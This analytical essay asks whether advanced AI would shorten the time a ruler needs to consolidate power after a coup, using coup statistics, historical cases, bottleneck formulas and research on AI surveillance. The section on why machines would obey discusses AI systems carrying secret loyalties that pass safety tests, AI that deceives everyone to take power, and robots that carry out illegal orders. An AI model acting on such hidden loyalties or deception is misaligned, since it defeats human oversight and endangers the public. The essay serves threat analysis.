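# Why consolidating power after a seizure could stay slow even with advanced AI

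## What consolidating power means and how long it has taken

Consolidation of power is the period after a seizure of the state in which the new rulers secure their hold against rivals, defectors and the public. Rulers seize state power either through a coup or by illegally removing the limits on an office they already hold. A coup can succeed overnight, but consolidation has usually taken much longer, and many rulers have lost office before finishing it.

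Some researchers expect advanced AI to shorten consolidation from years to months. Others doubt it, mostly because of friction, meaning anything that makes consolidation take longer than the ruler's information and planning ability alone would require. Suppose a general who took the capital yesterday learns today, with certainty, which forty colonels are disloyal. Having an accurate list doesn't make it any faster to arrest them, find others to run their regiments, or deal with how the loyal colonels react to the arrests.

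### Taking a state and keeping it

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-assisted takeovers at the research institute Forethought, describes the main routes to seizing power in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, senior officers send units to key buildings, intimidate likely opponents and announce over the radio that they are in charge. Davidson takes his explanation of how this works from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, and nearly all of them want to be on the winning side, so the plotters try to make each unit believe that the others have already accepted the coup. A common tactic is to gather the top commanders and tell them that everyone present has agreed, so that nobody objects. A tenth of the army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, as long as the soldiers who prefer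 it cannot find out how many they are.

An executive coup, also known as a self-coup or *autogolpe*, often has no clear moment when power is seized. A sitting head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and moves powers into the executive until no check remains. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades. By 2020 most observers regarded it as authoritarian, but the change has no obvious date. This makes it hard to measure how long consolidation takes, because an elected strongman does much of it before the seizure is complete, while a junta has to do it afterwards.

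Davidson thinks that once society accepts that the army backs the new leader, the hard work is over and the rest is detail. As a general rule that seems too quick. The belief that carried one coup to success can carry the next, and every officer has now watched it work. The new rulers still need:

- control of the armed forces, so that units carry out unpleasant orders and no commander expects to gain by marching on the capital;
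- a settlement with insiders, meaning the officers, ministers, party bosses and financiers who supported this seizure and could support another;
- a working administration that collects taxes, pays salaries and passes orders down;
- the ability to find opponents and deter them;
- public compliance, in the thin sense that people go to work, pay and obey, whatever they privately think.

The political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz observe in *How Dictatorships Work* that seizing power often does not give a group control of the bureaucracy, courts, police and army, and that many dictatorships collapse within a year or two.

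### How the risk of losing power changes with time

Coup statistics mostly measure seizure. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other state elites to unseat the chief executive, excluding self-coups. They call an attempt successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they concede is somewhat arbitrary. It excludes the Soviet plotters of August 1991, who displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, but it doesn't measure whether successful plotters kept power after the first week. Powell and Thyne found 457 attempts, of which 227, about half, succeeded. A larger registry, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters who get as far as an open attempt have therefore had roughly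 even odds of taking power.

The political scientist Milan Svolik's dataset on authoritarian leaders from 1946 to 2008 is a standard source on what happens after a seizure of power. *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern 2016), a doctoral dissertation that builds on Svolik's data, reports a median tenure of 3.5 years and a mean of 7.2. Excluding leaders who fell in their first year raises the median to six. About one in ten lasted twenty years or longer. Roughly two thirds of all the leaders lost power by non-constitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of that group.

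These figures imply that rulers do not all face the same constant risk of losing power. If they did, a median tenure of three and a half years would mean a yearly risk of about 18 per cent, and only about 2 per cent of rulers would reach their twentieth year. The real share is about five times higher. McGovern's own sample of 149 leaders who took office in 1990 or later shows a similar pattern, with forty lasting less than a year. The risk is highest in the first few years and declines until about year 14, when it rises again, apparently because of illness and old age. Only seven leaders in the sample left office that late, however.

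Svolik's explanation depends on the difference between contested and established autocrats. A contested autocrat governs with allies who could still carry out a coup, and that threat limits how far the ruler can cheat them. An established autocrat has taken so much power from the allies that they can no longer credibly threaten a coup. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* derives both types from one model of the struggle between a dictator and the ruling coalition. Consolidating power against insiders therefore means moving from contested to established. On McGovern's reading, most dictators never become established.

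How rulers fall fits this picture. In Svolik's data, coups account for 78 per cent of leaders' exits in years one to five, 74 per cent in years six to ten, 52 per cent in years eleven to fifteen, and 12 per cent among those who last 25 to 30 years. These are shares of exits, not yearly risks, so part of the decline occurs because old rulers die. Still, the share hardly falls in the first decade, so a ruler's own colleagues remain the main danger for a long time.

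It is harder to say whether surviving makes a ruler safer or whether safe rulers are simply the ones who survive. In an invented population where half the rulers face a 40 per cent risk of losing power every year, half face 5 per cent, and nobody's position ever improves, the average risk in the first year is 22.5 per cent. By the sixth year most of the weak rulers have gone, and the average among the remainder is about 8 per cent, even though no one has consolidated power. In a related criticism, McGovern calls Svolik's use of time in office as a stand-in for power "somewhat tautological" and tries to measure purges directly through cabinet turnover. The median of three and a half years is therefore how long a typical autocrat lasts, not how long consolidation takes, and the sample mixes heirs to secure regimes with officers who never gained firm control of theirs.

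How rulers take power also affects their risk of losing it. Zhu (2024), in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, finds that 158 of the 308 leaders who entered office irregularly (51 per cent) also left irregularly, compared with 14.5 per cent of those who entered by regular means. Coup leaders also face a significantly higher risk of removal than leaders who stage a self-coup, and 86 of 106 self-coups succeeded, a far higher rate than for ordinary coups. This is what one would expect if gaining control of institutions is the slow part, since a leader who stages a self-coup already controls the budget, appointments and the chain of command.

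However, a ruler can fall without the regime falling. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) found that military regimes lose leaders more often than other autocracies do, mostly to fellow officers. But when Geddes, Wright and Frantz traced 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, they found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. For example, after Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle and governed by the same basic rules. Treating each change of leader as a collapse underestimates the stability of autocracies by about half. Because a junta can be secure when its chairman is not, anyone claiming that AI would speed up consolidation has to specify whether they mean the leader's hold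 on power or the regime's.

### Germany and Ghana

Adolf Hitler took about eighteen months to consolidate power. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933, in a cabinet where conservatives outnumbered Nazis. After the Reichstag fire, an emergency decree of 28 February suspended civil liberties, and the police and Nazi stormtroopers arrested thousands of Communists. On 23 March, with its Communist members in custody or in hiding, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. A civil service law in April removed Jewish officials and political opponents but left most other civil servants in their jobs. Stormtroopers occupied the trade unions' offices on 2 May. By 14 July the Nazi Party was the only legal party.

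Hitler took longer to gain control of the armed forces. Army commanders feared the stormtroopers, whose leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted to absorb the army into a new force under his command. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, Hitler's men killed at least 85 people, including Röhm, other stormtrooper leaders and some conservative critics. When Hindenburg died on 2 August, Hitler took over the powers of the presidency, and soldiers swore a personal oath to him the same day. By then he was close to being what Svolik calls an established autocrat, though officers plotted against him in 1938 and tried to kill him in 1944.

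The regime did all this with telephones and card files, so consolidation is not always slow, even without advanced technology. But Hitler began with advantages that most coup-makers lack: the largest party in parliament, a private force of several hundred thousand men, conservative elites who thought they could use him, and a competent civil service that kept working. The speed seems to have come more from organised people already in place than from any unusual ability to gather or process information.

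Ghana's officers had no comparable machine. Colonel Ignatius Acheampong overthrew an elected government on 13 January 1972 and stayed in power for six and a half years, nearly twice the median in Svolik's data, without ever becoming secure. Inflation passed 100 per cent in 1977, and doctors, lawyers and other professionals went on strike. Fellow officers forced Acheampong out in July 1978. His successor, General Fred Akuffo, lasted eleven months before junior officers and soldiers installed Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings. Firing squads shot both former rulers in June 1979, and an elected president took office that September.

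Davidson cites Ghana, where a junta gave power back because discontent had spread through too much of society. Soldiers have relatives and neighbours, and the country could not function if everyone else stopped cooperating. Yet Rawlings seized power again on the last day of 1981 and this time stayed until January 2001, winning two elections. Ghana thus had both a failed consolidation and a durable one within a decade. Myanmar's army had long experience of government, but it soon faced a civil war after taking power in February 2021.

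### Three levels of AI

People who disagree about how AI would affect consolidation often have different AI systems in mind. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), for instance, concentrates on systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and public administration, and that can also control robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual labourers. It describes these capabilities as far beyond those of AI in 2025, and acknowledges that dictators still rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce. An objection that holds for present systems may not apply to the ones Forethought describes, so it helps to distinguish three levels of AI capability.

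Late-2026 systems, the AI models in use at the end of 2026, write software, sort through documents and images in bulk, and do long computer tasks with limited supervision. A ruler who has them still depends on human enforcers, meaning the soldiers, police, guards and officials who carry out coercion.

Expert-level AI matches human experts at cognitive work. It could do the desk job of an intelligence analyst, a logistics officer or a senior tax official, and could run as many copies as the available computers can support. The definition assumes no sudden supply of robots, only the machines that factories have built by then.

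Superhuman AI with capable robots outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work, including planning and engineering, and can also control machines that patrol a street, guard a prison or repair a substation. How many such machines exist and how soon they follow the software are separate questions, and much of the disagreement depends on them.

AI may not speed up all five requirements of consolidation equally. Finding opponents is largely an information problem, so even late-2026 systems might shorten it. A settlement with insiders depends on who can hurt whom, and good advice from AI may help a plotting general as much as the ruler. Control of the armed forces depends on whether humans carry the weapons. How quickly a ruler could consolidate power therefore depends on which parts get faster at each level of AI, and on whether the ruler could do without the parts that stay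 slow.

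## The case that AI would make consolidation fast

Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Any of them can refuse to cooperate, so some power stays spread through society whatever the constitution says. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI would remove this constraint, because a ruler could replace all three groups with systems loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing. The ruler could also replace the people who had backed the coup, including the closest allies, and govern without anyone's agreement.

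If machines made the arrests and software ran the regiments, a general with a list of forty disloyal colonels could remove them without other people's help. The loyal colonels would no longer command anything that could threaten the general. In Svolik's terms, a contested autocrat would become an established one without years of bargaining.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They draw on a theory in political science that dictators survive by satisfying a coalition of supporters who could otherwise abandon or overthrow them. A leader with automated soldiers, police and officials could rely on a much smaller coalition. Human supporters also waver over time, whereas a regime could copy loyal AI unchanged. Most of these writers work at Forethought, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups.

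### The argument in eight premises

Spelled out, the argument has eight premises, and each one is open to a different objection.

| Premise | What it concerns | Where the dispute lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rulers are insecure because they depend on enforcers, officials, workers and allies, who can refuse, stall or change sides. | Loyalty | Whether rulers also need people to believe in their right to rule |
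| 2. AI can run the offices of the state, from tax to payroll. | Cognitive work | How soon a new regime could join up government records and systems |
| 3. AI can find opponents and outplan them, and the opponents have no AI to match it. | Cognitive work | How many mistakes the system makes, and what people manage to hide from it |
| 4. Machines can replace enforcers, or enough of them to deter the rest. | Physical work | How quickly factories can supply robots, drones and sensors |
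| 5. Machines can replace essential workers, whose absence would quickly stop power, transport, food, communications or administration. | Physical work | Whether strikes keep their force |
| 6. The AI obeys the ruler personally, so the ruler can drop human allies. | Loyalty | Whether rulers still need elites and security forces |
| 7. The ruler can obtain and repair chips and machines even if foreign suppliers object. | Physical work | What sanctions can cut off |
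| 8. Each gain in control speeds up the next, so the whole process takes months. | Cognitive and physical work | Whether superhuman AI would remove the delays or only some of them |

Some of these premises can partly fail without weakening the conclusion much. A ruler can manage with a half-automated tax office, but a robot army that obeys someone else is worse than having no army.

### Running the state and finding opponents

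The argument is strongest for cognitive work, mainly because software is so easy to copy. Forethought estimates that if an AI worker needed no more computation than a human brain, a leading company could run one to ten billion of them by 2030. Each would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion human workers. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, but even a thousandth of that number, 5 to 50 million, would exceed the civilian staff of the US federal government, which is no more than about three million, so a ruler with access to such a system would have enough clerks.

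Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar system in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). His "powerful AI" would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, run in millions of copies, and work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He names four ways it could create or entrench an autocracy: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice.

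Surveillance is most directly relevant to the first months after a seizure. Amodei suggests that an AI surveillance system could break into almost any computer, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. It could then detect disloyalty as it forms. Propaganda seems less useful for consolidating power quickly, because the kind Amodei describes relies on personal AI companions that shape someone's opinions over months or years.

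Forethought adds a mechanism that needs no robots. Governments often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws selectively against opponents. Each prosecution might be lawful on its face. Replacing officials with AI would also remove a common source of delay, because officials who dislike an order can lose the file, ask for clarification or wait for the next minister. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that once AI has replaced the humans in government, nobody remains to refuse or slow-roll an unlawful order.

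All this assumes that the ruler's AI is much better than anyone else's. Forethought concedes that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because other groups could keep it in check. Amodei argues that any countermeasures people developed, such as their own drones and cyberdefences, would work only with comparably powerful AI, which a repressed population would not have. That seems right about the public, but less obviously so about a defence minister or security chief, who may control a data centre of their own.

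### Force without soldiers

For physical work, the fast view relies on machines that do not yet exist in the necessary form. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, enough to defeat any army and follow every citizen. The speed of consolidation would therefore depend heavily on how many machines factories could deliver, and how soon.

A ruler might need far fewer. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so automating part of an army could be enough. Hadshar makes the same point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit.

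This evidence is about seizing power, however. A few battalions can hold a palace and a broadcasting station, but they can't police a country, and the rest of the army is still intact afterward. During consolidation, a small automated force could plausibly protect the ruler. Human guards can join the next plot, and many have. If machine guards could not, a counter-coup would be much harder, even if ordinary soldiers and police still did everything else.

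The fast view is most convincing if automation comes before the seizure. Forethought describes four routes to a coup using military AI: a command structure that gives one person too much authority, secret loyalties built into the systems, hacking, and the rapid secret construction of a new force. The first three require an army that has already deployed autonomous systems. A country might spend a decade automating its army for ordinary reasons, such as competition with a foreign rival. A leader who then took control of that army would have enforcers from the first day, much as in a self-coup, and consolidation proper could be very short.

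Secret construction is much harder, because the plotters have to build the force themselves. Forethought argues that it could work because AI from one project could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and automated factories would have no workers who might expose the plot.

### Why the machines would obey

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would remove two restraints on a ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar emphasise that these people can demand something in return for their help. Amodei emphasises conscience, arguing that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because humans must carry out the orders, and humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. Automated enforcers would have no such limits. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that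 a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

History only partly supports this argument. Hitler found enough willing killers in the summer of 1934, and rulers since have rarely lacked them. Reluctance matters more when a regime needs many ordinary conscripts to fire on crowds that may include their neighbours. In those cases, machines would let a new ruler use force earlier and with less fear of mutiny.

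The machines would still have to obey the ruler rather than the law. Forethought expects that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and that military and government systems will face considerable scrutiny and pressure to follow the law. But it worries that leaders already have legitimate authority to build on. In one of its scenarios, a military buys AI-controlled robots in a hurry because tension with a rival power is rising. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, and in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders.

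A ruler who has already seized the state could demand obedience, and would have fewer courts and legislators to argue with. But AI also gives the ruler a new reason for suspicion. Forethought warns that company executives could build secret loyalties into AI systems that would pass safety tests and later act for a hidden master. It also considers systems that deceive everyone and take power for themselves. A dictator who replaces generals with software therefore has to trust whoever made it, and may be no better at checking the software's loyalty than the generals'. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration* accepts that fear of such betrayal might make power-seekers less willing to use AI at all.

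### How control could build on itself

Hadshar's article also describes three processes through which AI-enabled power might reinforce itself. People can use AI to seize institutions. Economic change can make some people or companies rich enough to influence those institutions or bypass them. And the public can become unable to understand what is happening and coordinate against it, because change is too fast or powerful people interfere. A group that seizes a government can more easily collect wealth and control information, wealth buys political influence, and a confused public is slower to resist. Hadshar expects those in power to use their AI advantage to secure their regimes.

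In the interview she gives a reason to think this cycle would run faster with AI. Today even a very rich person has trouble turning money into work, because people have particular skills and refuse some tasks, organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and raising more humans takes a long time. With AI, whoever has money and computers can make more copies of the AI immediately. A junta that captured the treasury could buy a loyal administration instead of recruiting one. On the fast view, AI could supply some of the organised manpower that Hitler had and Ghana's officers lacked. Some writers extend the cycle to an industrial explosion, in which factories build more factories and robots at an accelerating rate.

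The ruler first needs enough computers, and Hadshar grants that a shortage would slow consolidation. Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and argues for refusing to sell them to China's government. That makes sense only if foreign suppliers can constrain an autocrat. Amodei also notes that a government could seize large data centres on its own territory and run advanced AI on them, though this would not let it develop better models.

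Revenue from AI might also free a ruler from needing taxpayers. Hadshar compares it with oil, which by her rough figures provides 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Governments that depend on oil revenue often have little reason to care whether their citizens prosper. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or because it depends on oil less. Either explanation gives reason to worry about a country that has just had a coup and gets nearly all its revenue from AI. But Hadshar expects many of these economic effects to come late, so they would do more to preserve an established regime than to help a new one survive.

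### What the fast view's supporters say about timing

People who make this case say more about how secure a ruler could become than about how long that would take. Forethought says that "full automation won't happen overnight" and that militaries will be cautious, though it expects competition to push them into automating anyway. Amodei writes that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood, and his definition of powerful AI allows that the physical world's response time may limit what such AI can do.

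Amodei's most specific estimate is that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar work within one to five years, which already allows for slow adoption by some employers. A state might move faster, because a dictator can order a ministry to adopt software. Still, the estimate is in years and covers only junior office work. Amodei replies that slow adoption will "merely buy us time", and that physical jobs will not be safe for much longer, because powerful AI will speed up the development of robots and then control them.

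Hadshar agrees that military procurement can be very slow. Her example of a fast programme is the Manhattan Project, which she says took four or five years. The slowness worries her because a military with no habit of careful vetting might delay for years and then deploy everything in a rush. She also says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at the level it had reached when she spoke.

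MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technology does not speed up people or their institutions. If research accelerates tenfold while humans stay the same, they suggest, it is as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Courts, parties and strike committees would struggle to keep up with a ruler whose staff were AI, but a ruler who still relied on human officers would have to wait for them too.

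The order in which jobs disappear could also favour the opposition for a while. AI may automate office work well before manual work, and Hadshar accepts that manual workers might gain bargaining power before they lose it. A ruler who seized a country during that period could replace much of the civil service but would depend more than ever on lorry drivers and the people who repair power lines.

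## The case that consolidation would stay slow

Sceptics of fast consolidation argue that a ruler has to complete many different tasks to become secure, and that AI would speed up only some of them. The slowest remaining tasks would then determine how long consolidation takes. For example, a ruler who has automated the tax office but still needs lorry drivers has only partly consolidated power.

The general with forty disloyal colonels, for instance, can only learn whether the regiments will obey the new colonels by giving orders and watching what happens. A better plan only slightly shortens the time this takes.

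Consolidation would stay slow if even one task the ruler needs stayed slow. This may make the sceptics' case too easy to argue, since anyone can list tasks that take time. It is harder to show that a ruler couldn't manage without at least one of them.

### The bottleneck formula

Computer scientists have a formula for the same problem. They call it Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up a program only so far, because some steps have to run one after another. Let f be the share of the total time that AI accelerates, and k how many times faster it makes that share. Then:

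overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose that consolidation would take five years without AI, and that 60 per cent of this time (f = 0.6) goes on work AI can do ten times faster (k = 10), such as finding opponents, searching records and drafting decrees. Those three years of work would shrink to under four months, but the other two years would not change, so consolidation would take 2.3 years. Even if AI did its share instantly, consolidation would still take two years.

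The table shows how long the same five-year consolidation would take with other values of f.

| Share of the time that AI accelerates (f) | AI is ten times faster | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |
| 60% | 2.3 years | 2 years |
| 90% | 11 months | 6 months |
| 99% | 6.5 months | 18 days |

AI can cut consolidation from five years to six months only if it speeds up tasks that take up at least nine tenths of that time (f), no matter how much faster it makes them (k). Most of the disagreement is therefore about f. A smarter model that does the same desk work faster raises k, which soon stops helping, while robots that can replace prison guards raise f.

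These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured f for a real consolidation. The formula also gives only a ratio, so the result depends on how long consolidation would take without AI. Hitler needed about eighteen months, which would fall to about eight with f = 0.6 and k = 10. A ruler who already has a mass party and a working civil service could therefore finish within months even if the sceptics are right about the bottlenecks.

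Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a related argument about economic growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat each task in an economy as an essential "weak link". In a simple version of their model, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. When they project past automation forward, yearly growth reaches just 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links.

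This result only partly supports the case for slow consolidation. If the big gains come when the last few tasks are automated, years of modest gains from partial automation would be poor evidence that consolidation will stay slow.

### Bypassing tasks and running them in parallel

The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks done one after another. Supporters of the fast view can reject both assumptions. A ruler might skip a task, for example by disbanding a disloyal regiment instead of finding it a new colonel. A ruler might also do several tasks at once. If the two slow years in the example are two independent one-year tasks, doing them at the same time cuts the total from 2.3 years to 1.3.

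Rulers already work on several tasks at once, however. Hitler's government dealt with parliament, the civil service and the unions in the same spring, so historical durations already reflect some of the time saved this way. Some tasks also have to wait for others. For example, it is risky to dismiss the old police before the new force can patrol.

Parallel work also sends more decisions to the ruler at once. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models jobs in which a fraction of the decisions are new to the AI and need human judgement. As long as that fraction is above zero, the human effort grows in proportion to the size of the job. A dictator could avoid this by letting the AI make even the unfamiliar decisions, such as which minister to trust, but few dictators have delegated that much.

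Tom Davidson gives the most developed reply to bottleneck arguments in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The note is about AI research, where sceptics say a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit progress however many AI researchers there were. Davidson answers that people reorganise a process when one input becomes abundant, and that fast-thinking AI might do so in days or weeks instead of years. There are also often several routes to a goal, and only one has to work.

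Davidson uses an equation from economics with an extra parameter, ρ (rho), for how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Applied to consolidation, it becomes:

overall speed-up = ((1 − f) + f × k^ρ)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = −1, this is exactly Amdahl's law. As ρ rises towards zero, abundant AI work can more easily make up for the slow tasks. Davidson says estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, and thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

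In the five-year example with k = 10, changing ρ from −1 to −0.2 cuts the total time from 2.3 years to 1.4. With an infinite k, the same change cuts it from two years to nineteen days. The bottleneck argument therefore holds up fairly well for AI that makes some tasks ten times faster, but for superhuman AI it depends almost entirely on how far planning and engineering can substitute for everything else.

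There is no obvious way to estimate ρ for a dictatorship, but it is probably further below zero than for AI research. Everyone in a research laboratory wants the experiments to go faster, but after a coup, some of the people in charge of the slow tasks want the new ruler to fail. Colonels who see they will soon be unnecessary also have a reason to act against the ruler before that happens.

People who expect fast consolidation have two further replies. First, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti model innovation as spread evenly over all tasks, even though people have strong incentives to direct it at the bottlenecks. A ruler short of reliable guards, for example, would set the AI engineers to work on robots. Second, AI keeps improving. A general who starts with late-2026 systems and needs two years may finish with much better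 ones, so f could rise during the consolidation.

### Political scientists who study autocracies

The formula does not show which tasks are slow. To identify them, sceptics rely largely on political scientists who study how autocracies use technology, often with China as the main case. These scholars mostly ask how much control AI gives a regime, and do not estimate how long consolidation takes.

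Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) are the most sceptical. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, they argue that any system for predicting disloyalty has to trade false alarms against missed threats, and that better AI can shift this trade-off but not remove it. If officials check each alert before acting, the alerts pile up and much of the speed is lost. If nobody checks, even a small error rate produces thousands of mistakes across a country.

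But Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that the state often has the advantage at first, because surveillance systems need money and central coordination, and citizens take time to learn how to evade them. If the technology works best before people adapt to it, it could help a junta survive its weakest period.

Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who have long studied Chinese censorship, don't expect AI to automatically favor either governments or protesters. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Pan compares AI with social media, which many people called a liberation technology during the Arab Spring. It helped people coordinate but didn't bring democracy. Roberts adds that both protesters and governments used it, and the outcome depended on who used it better.

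Roberts thinks AI removes a constraint on surveillance. Governments used to have to recruit, train and monitor large numbers of people to read posts and watch neighbours. These people also had motives of their own, which a machine might not have. But dissidents find out what the government is watching and change their habits, so the government has to watch more, and the dissidents adapt again.

Pan is unsure whether AI will make it easier for the state to find things out, because the same models that read messages for the state also write vast numbers of new ones. Pan also doubts that easily produced AI propaganda will persuade many people, because human attention remains limited.

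Roberts also describes a finding by the political scientist Eddie Yang about how AI recognises dissent. It learns from examples, but these are scarce in a censored country because people keep dangerous opinions to themselves. In a crisis, people suddenly say what they had been hiding, and the system fails to recognise it as dissent. This seems especially relevant to a new regime, because the months after a seizure are often a crisis of this kind.

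Opponents can use AI as well. Roberts suggests that a few people with AI agents could search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, work that once needed an organisation the police could break up. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) also argues that AI makes it harder for autocrats to hide corrupt practices, though it calls AI a crucial tool of repression. Opponents need access to AI to use it this way, and Pan points out that Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so people can run and modify them without the companies' permission.

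### China's record and the shortcut for newcomers

In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) treat China as the best test of whether AI strengthens autocratic control, and find the results ambiguous. Surveillance has made it much harder to organise anonymously, but the China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital control has deepened.

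Their explanation is that many protests start from unpaid wages, seized land or polluted water, and deleting posts about these problems doesn't solve them. People can still organise by word of mouth, and deleting a post can alert readers that something important has happened. Constant monitoring may also reduce trust in the institutions that do it, which could add to the discontent.

This shows that surveillance doesn't end protest. It is weaker evidence that consolidation would stay slow, because the Chinese Communist Party secured its rule long before it had facial recognition, and a regime can tolerate many local protests about wages. A new ruler mainly needs to stop protests from spreading or splitting the army.

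Carrozza and colleagues also point out that China's system relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations, which were part of everyday life long before the cameras were. China took decades to build this system. A new junta can buy cameras and software, but it would still have to build a network of loyal people who know their neighbours.

They nevertheless conclude that for countries moving towards autocracy, AI is "more enabling than constraining". Governments that could never have built China's system can now buy large parts of it ready-made. This weakens the case for slow consolidation, since a ruler who has just seized power is often more like these governments than like China's. AI might save such a ruler years of work, even if it does little for a dictatorship that already watches everyone.

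### Where the sceptics disagree

Researchers disagree about how much backlash surveillance would cause. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect wrongful accusations to turn people against the regime. Roberts replies that more accurate surveillance might cause less resentment and so strengthen the system. Pan thinks the number of people affected matters most. China's lockdowns provoked protests in 2022 because they disrupted daily life for much of the population, but if most people notice only a fall in street crime, they may never object. Pan has also argued that Chinese officials accept many false positives to avoid missing a real threat.

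Scholars also disagree about how far AI will help rulers control their own staff. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use AI to root out officials who leak or work slowly on purpose. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, accepts that AI offers rulers ways to monitor or replace disloyal subordinates, but doubts that it will free them from the problem of disloyalty. If Nagawa is right, resistance from officials, one of the main things that slow consolidation, could shrink well before any robots arrive.

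Other sceptics compare AI with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, point to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but took time to spread. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. Their argument applies only partly to dictatorships. Companies adopt AI slowly partly because of regulators, courts and professional rules. A dictator can suspend all of these by decree, but cannot as easily shorten the time it takes to retrain staff and rebuild procedures.

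### What the sceptics do not claim

Consolidation could stay slow even if AI made it easier to seize power. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because breaking one link can disable a whole chain. The same asymmetry may apply to coups, since plotters only have to break a few links for a few days, while the new rulers have to keep the whole chain working for years.

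The sceptics accept that AI repression can be severe. Carrozza and colleagues describe how the authorities in Xinjiang combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population on an unprecedented scale. But such a system can do enormous harm to the people it targets without making a new ruler safe from a coup.

Slow consolidation can also succeed, and a modest acceleration would help the ruler a lot. The median autocrat's tenure implies a risk of losing power of about 18 per cent a year, if the risk is constant. At that rate, a ruler has a 37 per cent chance of lasting five years and a 63 per cent chance of lasting 2.3 years. This comparison is rough because the real risk is higher at the start.

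## How quickly robots, drones and sensors could replace human enforcers

Machines could replace soldiers, police and prison guards only if they could do the work, and only as fast as someone could build them from motors, gears and sensors, then deliver, charge and repair them.

### Robot output in 2025

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots factories made in 2025 and how fast output could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The doubling time is how long yearly output takes to double on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

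| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged "robot dogs") | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

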